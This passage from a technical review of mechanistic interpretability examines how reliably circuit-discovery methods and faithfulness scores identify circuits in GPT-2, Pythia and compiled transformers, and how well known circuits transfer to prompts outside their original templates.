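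The argument fails for the small gradients, which the training itself may have created. GPT-2 small is much less certain of its answers on the indirect-object prompts, so its loss is usually far from flat there. A method that depends on gradients at the clean prompt could therefore fail on InterpBench but work on GPT-2, and plain EAP's good results on the hand-found circuits are some evidence of this. Lindner and colleagues had warned that some methods might rely on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. A failure on InterpBench is a good reason to look for the cause, which is easier to find in a small model with a known circuit, but it does not by itself rule a method out.

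A method's success on these benchmarks predicts less about how it will perform on naturally trained transformers than its failure does. Mueller and colleagues describe the InterpBench tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes continuing concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. A more basic limit comes from SIIT, which guarantees, as far as it works, that the network contains one small circuit and that nothing else influences the answer. It trains away the kinds of backup heads and negative heads that complicate the circuit in GPT-2. InterpBench can therefore test whether a method finds a small separate circuit when one exists, but not what the method returns when a behaviour has no such circuit, which may be the normal situation in a language model.

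One way to make the models more realistic is to plant several circuits in the same network. The models released as *polysemantic benchmarks* do this with SIIT, so that several known circuits use the same MLP for different tasks. The aim was to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as many neurons in language models do, but the researchers did not assume that training would produce them. A method tested on these models would have to separate the edges that serve one task from those that serve another, which single-task networks never require. These models are still tiny compared with a language model, and people still choose the circuits in advance.

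Planted circuits can also test the step after discovery, which is explaining what each component does. Each component of a circuit compiled from a RASP program implements a particular variable, so the program provides a reference for checking explanations that a list of edges alone does not. Khan and colleagues wrote a reference description for each of the 163 components in their 84 circuits. They then gave language-model agents the circuit and example inputs and outputs, and asked them to work out each component's role through experiments. The best agent assigned 79% of the components to the correct one of five general roles, and the best score for identifying the overall task was 83%. Khan and colleagues left out the models for indirect object identification, since an agent might know that circuit from published work and recite it without examining the network.

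## Testing whether the scores themselves pick the right circuit

Every comparison of discovery methods assumes that better circuits get better scores. Researchers can test this by keeping the prompts and the circuit fixed and changing only how they compute the score. They can also score two circuits and check whether the better one gets the better score. Most of these tests concern faithfulness, which many methods optimise directly.

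### One circuit with many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues measured the same circuit again with small changes to the procedure. By their count, anyone testing a circuit makes six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
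- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to remove the clean signal from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model

They compared seven earlier studies, including the three behind the templated tasks and the one that introduced ACDC, and found that no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, separately at each token position. Other reasonable choices give different results:

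| Change to the original procedure | Effect on the IOI circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though for edges the difference could be chance |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

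Such changes can push this one circuit's score above 100% or below 0%. Edge ablation at the circuit's own token positions comes closest to testing what Wang and colleagues proposed, and it gives a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than GPT-2 does.

The order of averaging can change the score substantially. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

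Some of the six choices have a right answer. Researchers should ablate edges if the circuit is a set of edges, and ablate at specific token positions if the circuit specifies them. The other choices depend on what researchers want the circuit to explain. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if an IOI circuit should include the components that determine whether the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it should leave them out.

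Two faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if they were measured in the same way. A method that optimises faithfulness can also return different circuits under different ablations, as the position edge in the compiled x-proportion model showed.

### What an average hides

The score also varies widely from prompt to prompt under the same procedure. Miller and colleagues found that scores on the middle half of the IOI prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers are probably prompts on which GPT-2 barely distinguishes the two names. The spread in the middle half is more worrying, because it means the circuit gets its good average partly by overshooting the model on some prompts and falling short on others.

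Prompts the model gets wrong are a useful test, because a circuit that only performs the task well will get them right where the model doesn't. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, counted how often a circuit picks the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong. On IOI they compared only the logits of the two names, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. On docstrings they used 14 candidate names, and the four-layer model made 3,536 errors on 10,000 prompts. They left out greater-than because the model's top answer is always valid.

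| Circuit | Mean ablation, model right | Mean ablation, model wrong | Resample ablation, model right | Resample ablation, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, hand-found | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |
| Docstring, hand-found | 77.1% | 35.8% | 47.2% | 38.9% |
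| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 67.7% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 56.3% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

With mean ablation, the hand-found IOI circuit has a normalised faithfulness of 0.956, but it chooses the right name on about 85% of the prompts where GPT-2 chooses the wrong one. These prompts barely affect the score because they make up less than 1% of the total. With resample ablation, the circuit matches more of GPT-2's errors, but it also disagrees with GPT-2 more often on the prompts GPT-2 gets right. With only two names to choose from, random guessing would match half of the errors, so a noisier circuit matches more of them by chance.

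EAP-IG's circuit best reproduces the model's errors on IOI, but it has 6,498 edges, a fifth of those in the graph. On docstrings, EAP-IG's circuit reproduces the model's errors about as well as the model's correct answers, so a circuit can in principle reproduce both.

The search objective is not an obvious cause of the problem, since ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all minimised the KL divergence from the model's own output, including its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also considered whether errors were too rare to influence the search. Giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC raised average agreement on IOI errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Another possibility is that the model's errors have narrow margins, so any small disturbance could reverse them. When errors were compared with correct answers of equally narrow margin, the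 gap in agreement remained for every IOI circuit and most docstring circuits, though it shrank on some other tasks.

They then searched for what the hand-found IOI circuit was missing, starting with its 26 heads and adding 63 outputs of other heads at particular token positions. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind never raised agreement on errors above 41.3%. Biasing the circuit towards the subject's name, by an amount that lost about as many correct answers, raised it to 20.4%.

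Much of the missing influence comes from the object being given. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In 107 of them, the correct name ranked higher again when the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from the object word with information from a prompt about a "snack". The object word apparently affects how the S-Inhibition Heads read the repeated name, and the Name Movers then attend to the wrong name. Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm does not use the object.

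The hand-found circuit can still be a good account of how GPT-2 usually finds the indirect object, but it is a poor tool for diagnosing why GPT-2 sometimes fails. Someone who looked only at its average faithfulness would have no reason to suspect this.

### Three strict tests and an easier one

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaced the single score with statistical tests of three properties that an ideal circuit should have.

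The equivalence test compares the circuit $C$ with the model $M$ prompt by prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's task score minus the model's on a random prompt. The circuit passes unless the data contradict

$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon$$

With a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit should score higher than the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. Because the test ignores the size of the difference, a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes.

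The independence test removes the circuit from the model and scores what is left. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the remainder's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score. If the two scores are dependent, some of the relevant information remains outside the circuit.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. Removing an edge $e$ changes the task score $s$ by an average of

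$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big| s(C) - s(C \setminus \{e\}) \big|$$

Shi and colleagues decide how small a change is negligible by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new edges and recording the change. They repeat this thousands of times, assuming that random additions are useless. A circuit fails if the data show that at least one of its own edges does not have a larger effect than 90% of these random additions.

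They applied the tests to the three hand-found circuits, two compiled ones and an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences in a small two-layer model:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, x-proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled, list reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
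| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. The two circuits from GPT-2 small fail all of them, and the two from small trained models fall in between. However, passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test found no problem in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one.

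The failures on minimality are large. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. On IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute to components such as the negative heads.

These edges also make the recovery scores harder to interpret, because Shi and colleagues used the same edge lists as Conmy and colleagues. If 20% of the IOI edges and half of the greater-than edges were idle, a method that ranked the idle edges at random and all others correctly would have AUCs of about 0.90 and 0.75. ACDC scored 0.853 on greater-than, above the 0.75 limit this would imply, so many of the removable edges probably carry a signal that ACDC detects but that other edges duplicate.

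A circuit that fails the three strict tests can still be more faithful than random circuits. In an easier test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit found by hand with 100 random circuits assembled from paths through the model. The IOI and greater-than circuits contain about 3% and 1% of the model's edges, but they were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the edges. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

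The comparison with a random circuit containing 90% of the edges is a less demanding test than it sounds. If a task has 20 indispensable edges and each has a 90% chance of being in the random circuit, all 20 are present only 12% of the time. The result shows that the researchers found edges the model can't do without, but a circuit with many superfluous edges could also pass this test.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by, especially with resample ablation. On IOI and greater-than, resample-ablating the circuit alone changed the model's behaviour more than resample-ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation.

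### Looking for circuits in scrambled networks

Random circuits are a baseline for judging a single circuit. Researchers can get a baseline for a whole method by running it on a network that does not have the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues did this for the induction task, in which a model should complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They shuffled the weights within each layer of the two-layer model, which destroyed its ability to do the task but kept general features such as the typical size of its activations.

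They then ran ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP on the scrambled network, with the trained network's output as the target. A trustworthy method should fail here, since the scrambled network has no induction circuit to find. All three methods reached a much lower KL divergence on the trained network, so their results do depend on something the network learned. But with zero ablation, Subnetwork Probing and HISP also reduced the divergence on the scrambled network, and Subnetwork Probing did so to some extent with resample ablation.

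For Subnetwork Probing, a likely reason is that it trains its masks. Choosing which parts of a network to switch off is a way of fitting the network to a target, and earlier work had found subnetworks that perform well in networks with random weights. Some of the resulting circuit's faithfulness may therefore come from the search itself. Conmy and colleagues describe the two methods as somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

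The control is easy to run and doesn't need a reference circuit, so it would be a sensible routine check. The published result covers only one task on a model with 305 edges. In GPT-2 small, a method that trains a mask for each of 32,491 edges has far more freedom to fit a target, so the problem could well be worse there.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

To compare methods, a score only has to rank circuits correctly, even if its absolute values are imperfect. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether scores do this on IOI, greater-than, docstrings, acronym prediction, and ten InterpBench models with planted circuits. They compared only circuits of equal size.

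Each circuit received two measurements. Faithfulness, $F$, was the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. Behaviour, $Q$, was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's answers, or on greater-than the share of answers that were valid years. They always measured $Q$ with resample ablation, while for $F$ they also tried mean and zero ablation. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the circuit $B$ with the better behaviour has the lower faithfulness:

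$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Geng and colleagues kept search algorithms out of the first experiment by making circuits themselves. They edited the reference circuits, replacing anywhere from a single component or edge to 75% of them with others from outside the circuit. With resample ablation, ranking by faithfulness put between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits in the wrong order on the four language-model tasks.

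With zero ablation, the misranking rate on greater-than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with higher faithfulness gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often on average. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation in comparisons between the IOI reference circuit and edited versions of it, misranking 3.9% of pairs rather than 33.9%.

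They then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each method returned. These are the results for the language-model tasks with resample ablation:

| Method | Misranked pairs | Average loss of behaviour in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

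The misranking rate reaches 24.4%, but the losses are small. With 100 test prompts, a one-point difference is a single prompt, so chance differences between the two sets of prompts probably explain a good part of the misranking. The rate also depends on how similar the circuits are, and EAP-IG has the highest rate partly because its circuits differ little, averaging 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on greater-than. Choosing the more faithful of two EAP-IG circuits would sometimes mean choosing the worse one, but the loss would usually be very small.

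Changing the metric made little difference. Across the four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. The choice of ablation mattered more. KL divergence misranked 27.6% of the same pairs under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it works well with the replaced signals, whether or not it does what the intact model does. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits that stayed misranked on new prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and recomputed the faithfulness of both. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration reversed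 the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough, typically the excluded inputs of a single component.

This is good evidence that rankings can depend on a few replaced signals, but weaker evidence that the restored ranking is the true one. The search tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, and a ranking based on a small difference may be easy to reverse in either direction. It would be useful to measure how often the same search overturns rankings that were already correct.

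A deeper problem is that $Q$ is itself an ablation test. It ranks circuits with the signals outside them resampled, which creates the same kind of distorted context. When $F$ uses resample ablation, the two scores differ only in their prompts and in how they compare outputs, so distortion alone can't explain why they disagree. When $F$ uses zero ablation, a high misranking rate means that zero and resample ablation rank the circuits differently, which extends Miller and colleagues' finding from single scores to rankings. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs under their test without being the actual mechanism.

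### When many circuits pass

Many different circuits may also get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

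They ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations.

Starting from the algorithm did not help pick the right circuit. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match with the same kind of swap that interchange intervention training uses. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

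The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, possibly because it left the network with less spare capacity. Choosing the smallest circuit did not reliably single out one explanation.

Some of these numbers make the problem look worse than it is. Many of the 85 circuits presumably contain others, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. The test was also easy to pass, because XOR has only four inputs apart from noise and the circuits only had to give the right answer. A language model's output over thousands of tokens constrains a circuit much more. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear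 with scale should show why.

If several circuits are equally valid, a recovery score penalises a method for returning any circuit other than the reference. A faithfulness score avoids this unfairness but gives no reason to prefer one valid circuit over another. Méloux and colleagues note that this ambiguity need not matter if people only want to predict or control the model. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know which algorithm the model uses.

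Mathematical proof can remove some of the other doubts about a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses software that proves statements about all inputs in a continuous region. The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network and uses the software to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. One version of the proof covers all small changes to an input. Another covers all the ablation values the network could produce on inputs from a given region, so the result no longer depends on a particular corrupted example.

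The tests used image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, only 46.5% of the circuits found by checking sample inputs stayed within the tolerance for all small changes to the image. On a dataset of runway images, 9.5% did. The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger and always stayed within the tolerance by construction, but on CIFAR-10 each took about 50 minutes to find, while checking sample inputs took a fraction of a second.

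Hadad and colleagues also clarify what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Their example is a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that combines six parts with XOR, written $\oplus$. In order, the parts compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the constant 0. Identical parts cancel in pairs, so the network outputs $x_2$.

The first three parts together give the right output, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. A search that removes one part at a time would stop there, even though the first part is sufficient on its own. A greedy search provably avoids this problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. The paper's guarantees have this property under certain conditions. Ordinary faithfulness does not, because adding a component such as a negative head can lower the score.

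Even so, five different circuits in the example are exactly faithful and contain no removable part. One is the first part alone. The other four are pairs, because the second and fourth parts, $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, together also give $x_2$ for every input, and each has a duplicate that can replace it. A proof of faithfulness would apply to all five circuits, and only a preference for the smallest would decide between them.

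Researchers who use proofs must also choose the region of inputs and ablation values. For images, a natural choice is all pictures that differ slightly from a given one. There is no similarly obvious choice for sentences, because changing one word can change the task. The software does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so researchers must still rely on samples of prompts for the circuits in GPT-2 small.

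## Running a known circuit on prompts outside its template

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, it should still match the model when the task is worded differently. To test this, researchers compare a circuit they found on one template with the full model, using prompts that the template could not have produced. The scores of the hand-found circuits so far all come from the same kind of prompts researchers used to find them.

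### Prompts that repeat both names

The three-step IOI algorithm gives no answer when both names are repeated. Nainani and colleagues wrote two sets of such prompts by adding one or two short statements about the recipient to the IOI templates. They ran GPT-2 small and the 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, with mean ablation outside the circuit. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

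| Prompt type | Example | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | When Mary and John went to the park, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | When Mary and John went to the park, Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench. John gave a drink to | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

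On a DoubleIO prompt, the algorithm removes both names, leaving no name to output. On a TripleIO prompt, "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, so a version of the algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name would give the wrong answer, "John". GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" on both, giving it about 89% of the two names' combined probability on DoubleIO prompts and 77% on TripleIO prompts.

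The circuit does better than the model on both variants. The extra statements cut the model's logit difference by up to two thirds, while the circuit's stays around 3. The faithfulness of 2.586 therefore comes mostly from the model getting worse.

### Why the circuit beats the model

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage to the ablation and named the effect "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject. It works as follows on a DoubleIO prompt.

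1. In the full model, the Duplicate Token Heads run at every position. They can mark the second "Mary" as a repeated name as well as the second "John".
2. The published circuit includes these heads only at S2, because in the original template the subject is the only name that occurs twice. The test therefore replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average, which removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated.
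3. The Induction Heads and S-Inhibition Heads now receive a signal about one repeated name, "John".
4. The S-Inhibition Heads turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John", so the Name Movers copy "Mary".

The circuit thus receives information that the full model does not. The person setting up the test has to label the position of S2, which always holds the wrong name. Cutting every other route into the Duplicate Token Heads in effect marks that name as the one to rule out.

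The attention patterns support this account. For each head, Nainani and colleagues divided the attention that helps the right answer by the attention that hurts it. In the full model the ratio is close to 1 for Duplicate Token Head 3.0, Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-Inhibition Head 8.6, so these heads hardly distinguish the two repeated names. In the circuit all four attend more to the subject, and the ratio for 8.6 rises above 2.

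The other three S-Inhibition Heads attend more to "John" than to the second "Mary" in the full model, which helps explain why GPT-2 usually gets these prompts right without ablation. S2 hacking explains why the circuit does better than the full model, but it doesn't explain all of the circuit's success.

The effect does not appear on ordinary IOI prompts, where S2 is the only repeated name and the ablation has no competing signal to remove. A set of heads that suppressed whatever name stood at S2, repeated or not, could have scored just as well on the original test.

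### The same heads with more inputs

Nainani and colleagues looked for a circuit on each variant to find out how the full model handles the new prompts. They started from the original circuit and restored some of the routes the ablation had cut. The routes that brought the circuit's behavior closest to the full model's run from the second "Mary" to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads. Restoring them adds 10 edges, and a TripleIO prompt needs another 10 for the third "Mary".

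Adding these edges lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621 on DoubleIO and from 3.174 to 0.974 on TripleIO, which gives faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.79. The circuit becomes worse at the task, and this brings it closer to the model, though only slightly on DoubleIO. The new edges carry the information that "Mary" is also repeated, so the S-Inhibition Heads partly suppress the right answer.

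The new circuits contain all 26 of the original heads, and their edges overlap with the original circuit by 92% and 85%. The edge figures aren't very informative on their own, because the original circuit has 110 edges in this count and the researchers added 10 or 20 to it, so the overlap had to be 110/120 and 110/130.

They also repeated the path patching search over all of GPT-2's heads, and the result is a better argument for reuse. The search could have found new Name Movers or S-Inhibition Heads, but the heads with the largest effects were the ones Wang and colleagues had found on the original template.

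Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems right about the heads, but it is harder to accept for the circuit they began with, which describes the model poorly on both variants. The high logit differences come from the ablation, so they are not evidence for it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the circuit. If it is a list of heads and the connections between them, the variants need nothing new, because the added edges feed the same heads from another position. But the original study also includes token positions in the circuit, and by that definition it has to grow with each repetition.

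The three-step algorithm is incomplete on either definition, because it has no step that would favour "Mary" once the model has marked both names as repeated. Nainani and colleagues found that the model and the new DoubleIO circuit both do better when the recipient's name comes first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found that GPT-2's circuits for ordinary IOI prompts group by the order of the two roles.

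They suggest that the deciding component is Previous Token Head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name comes first. But when the recipient comes first, this head should help mark the recipient as repeated, which should lower performance, and performance is higher instead. A cruder rule, avoiding the most recent name, would fit all three kinds of prompt because that name is always the giver, but the experiments don't test this rule.

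### Greater-than beyond spans of years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already tried something similar with the greater-than circuit. They kept the format of the answer, two digits after a prefix such as "17", and changed the sentence around it. In the table, YY again stands for the two digits the model should compare its answer with. The percentages are the share of the model's performance that remains when only the year-span circuit is intact.

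| Prompt | GPT-2 small's answers | Role of the year-span circuit |
|---|---|---|
| An event started in 17YY and ended in 17… | Larger than YY | Recovers 98.8% |
| A price ranges from $17YY to $17… | Larger than YY | Recovers 88.9% |
| A rising sequence ending in 17YY, 17… | Larger than YY | Recovers 67.8% |
| An event ended in 17YY and started in 17… | Larger than YY, which is wrong | Recovers over 90% |
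| An event lasted from 7YY BC to the year 7… | Larger than YY, which is wrong | Recovers over 90% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17… | YY itself, which is wrong | Model uses other components |
| A falling sequence ending in 16YY, 16… | Spread around YY | Model uses other components |

The circuit transfers well to events that start and end, and to prices. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that it transfers less well to rising sequences because GPT-2 uses MLP 7 and two more attention heads there, in addition to the whole year-span circuit. Adding these three components raises the recovery to 90.3%.

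The circuit reproduces GPT-2's mistake on the BC prompts, where later years have smaller numbers. This is more persuasive evidence than a match on correct answers, because a circuit that merely computed sensible end years would not be expected to make the same mistake. The IOI circuit did not reproduce GPT-2's mistakes on the DoubleIO prompts, and Zhang and colleagues found the same on ordinary IOI prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong.

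The failures also narrow down what the circuit does. The prompt "17YY is smaller than 17" calls for the same comparison that the circuit performs, but GPT-2 does not use the circuit there. On random sequences of four-digit numbers, any continuation would be acceptable, yet GPT-2 mostly continues short sequences with a larger number. The share of larger numbers falls to half once the sequence has 20 entries. The year-span circuit is also active on these sequences. It looks more like a mechanism for counting upwards that certain contexts trigger, sometimes wrongly, than a general comparison of numbers.

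Hanna, Liu and Variengien describe these checks as mainly qualitative. All the prompts also end with the first digits of a number, so the checks give little evidence of how GPT-2 compares quantities in other kinds of text.

### IOI heads in a question about colours

The heads of a known circuit may also be used in a task that looks quite different. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. Each prompt begins with a solved example, so that the model answers with a colour. It then lists three objects, such as a green cup, a red pen and a blue bowl, and asks for the colour of one.

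GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so they used the next larger version, GPT-2 medium. They first repeated the IOI analysis on it and found the same kinds of heads in the same arrangement. One difference is that the main negative head lowers only the logit of the repeated subject, not of every name, and it affects the logit difference more than any other head does.

They then used path patching to find the heads that matter for the colour task. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy one of several candidates to the output, but the signal between these two stages differs. In IOI, the inhibition heads steer the copying heads' attention away from one of the names. In the colour task, heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers move information about the object in the question to the end of the prompt, which steers the copying heads' attention towards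 the correct colour. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give.

Taking the top 2% of heads at each stage gives 32 heads across the two tasks, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both circuits. Three inhibition heads and the negative head appear only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appear only in the colour circuit.

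The 78% overlap between the IOI and colour circuits is not typical of two arbitrary tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI. In the same model, the greater-than circuit shares 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit. A circuit for naming a country's capital shares 4 of its 16, and those 4 are all copying heads. The overlap may also depend on the size of the model. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task, five are the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of those heads seem to copy words in both tasks.

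GPT-2 medium always names one of the three colours in the question but is right only half the time. Its three inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new errors. It was 81.5% when they forced only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they forced only the negative head.

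The experimenters had to know the right answer to pick the wrong colours, which makes the improvement less impressive. As with S2 hacking, the set-up points to the answers the model should avoid. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so directing it at the wrong colours was almost bound to help. The copying heads' response is better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit.

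These experiments show that the model reuses parts and that the parts interact similarly in both tasks, but not that the IOI circuit can do the colour task. The circuit would presumably fail if the rest of the model were ablated, since without the content gatherers it has no access to the object in the question.

### An agreement circuit and an adverb

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested transfer without ablating the rest of the model, so their results cannot come from an effect like S2 hacking. They studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a language model with 16 layers and about a billion parameters. They found their circuit on prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", which should continue with "is", and selected its parts partly by hand.

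The circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject position. Head 7 in layer 13 carries this information to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the logits of singular and plural verbs.

To test it, Yao and colleagues pair each sentence with one whose subject has the other number. Let $G^b$ be the log-probability of the original sentence's verb form minus that of the other form, when the model reads the original sentence, and let $G^s$ be the same quantity when it reads the paired sentence. They then run the model on the original sentence but give the circuit $C$ the activations it has on the paired one, which yields $G^{C \leftarrow s}$. The sufficiency of the circuit is

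$$\frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

Sufficiency is 1 if changing the circuit's activations has the same effect as changing the subject. On the original template, $G^b$ is 3.48, $G^s$ is −3.48 and $G^{C \leftarrow s}$ is −2.30, so sufficiency is 5.78/6.96, or 83%. The rest of the model still processes the original subject, and the circuit has to override its effect.

| Prompts | Sufficiency |
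|---|---|
| Original template | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | 83% |
| Adjective before the second noun | 86% |
| Two adjectives before the second noun | 88% |
| Opening word or short phrase such as "Clearly" | 81% |
| Opening phrase of place | 85% |
| Relative clause ("The guard that liked the doctor") | 89% |
| Relative clause ("The guard that the doctor liked") | 80% |
| Subject alone ("The guard") | 78% |
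| New subjects | 82% |
| New verbs | 85% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb ("The guard near the doctors often") | 42% |

Adding an adverb breaks the pattern. The model handles these prompts well, with a $G^b$ of 3.70, but swapping the circuit's activations only lowers this to 0.56. The model still slightly favors the verb that fits the original subject, so components outside the circuit must account for much of its performance on these prompts.

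Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the end of the prompt may be specific to positions right after a noun phrase. The last word need not be a noun, since the circuit also works after "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb. An adverb such as "often", however, already belongs to the verb phrase. Perhaps after such an adverb the ten neurons at the subject still work as before, and Pythia-1b only uses different neurons to choose the verb. To test this, Yao and colleagues propose holding the earlier part of the circuit fixed and searching again for the neurons that choose the verb.

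The Wikipedia result supports a narrower claim than "natural text" suggests. Nearly all of the 80 sentences begin with "The", a noun and a prepositional phrase, as in "The walls of the nave", so they vary the template's vocabulary more than its structure. The adverb was a small change by comparison, and nobody would have predicted its effect from the other scores.

### What a transfer score can support

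Successful transfer is good evidence that a circuit is not tied to one wording, provided that the circuit is small, since the full model would transfer perfectly to every prompt. In the study that introduced EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues ran circuits for several tasks on each other's prompts and divided each score by the score of the task's own circuit. The year, price and sequence versions of greater-than transferred well in every direction, while most unrelated tasks scored near zero.

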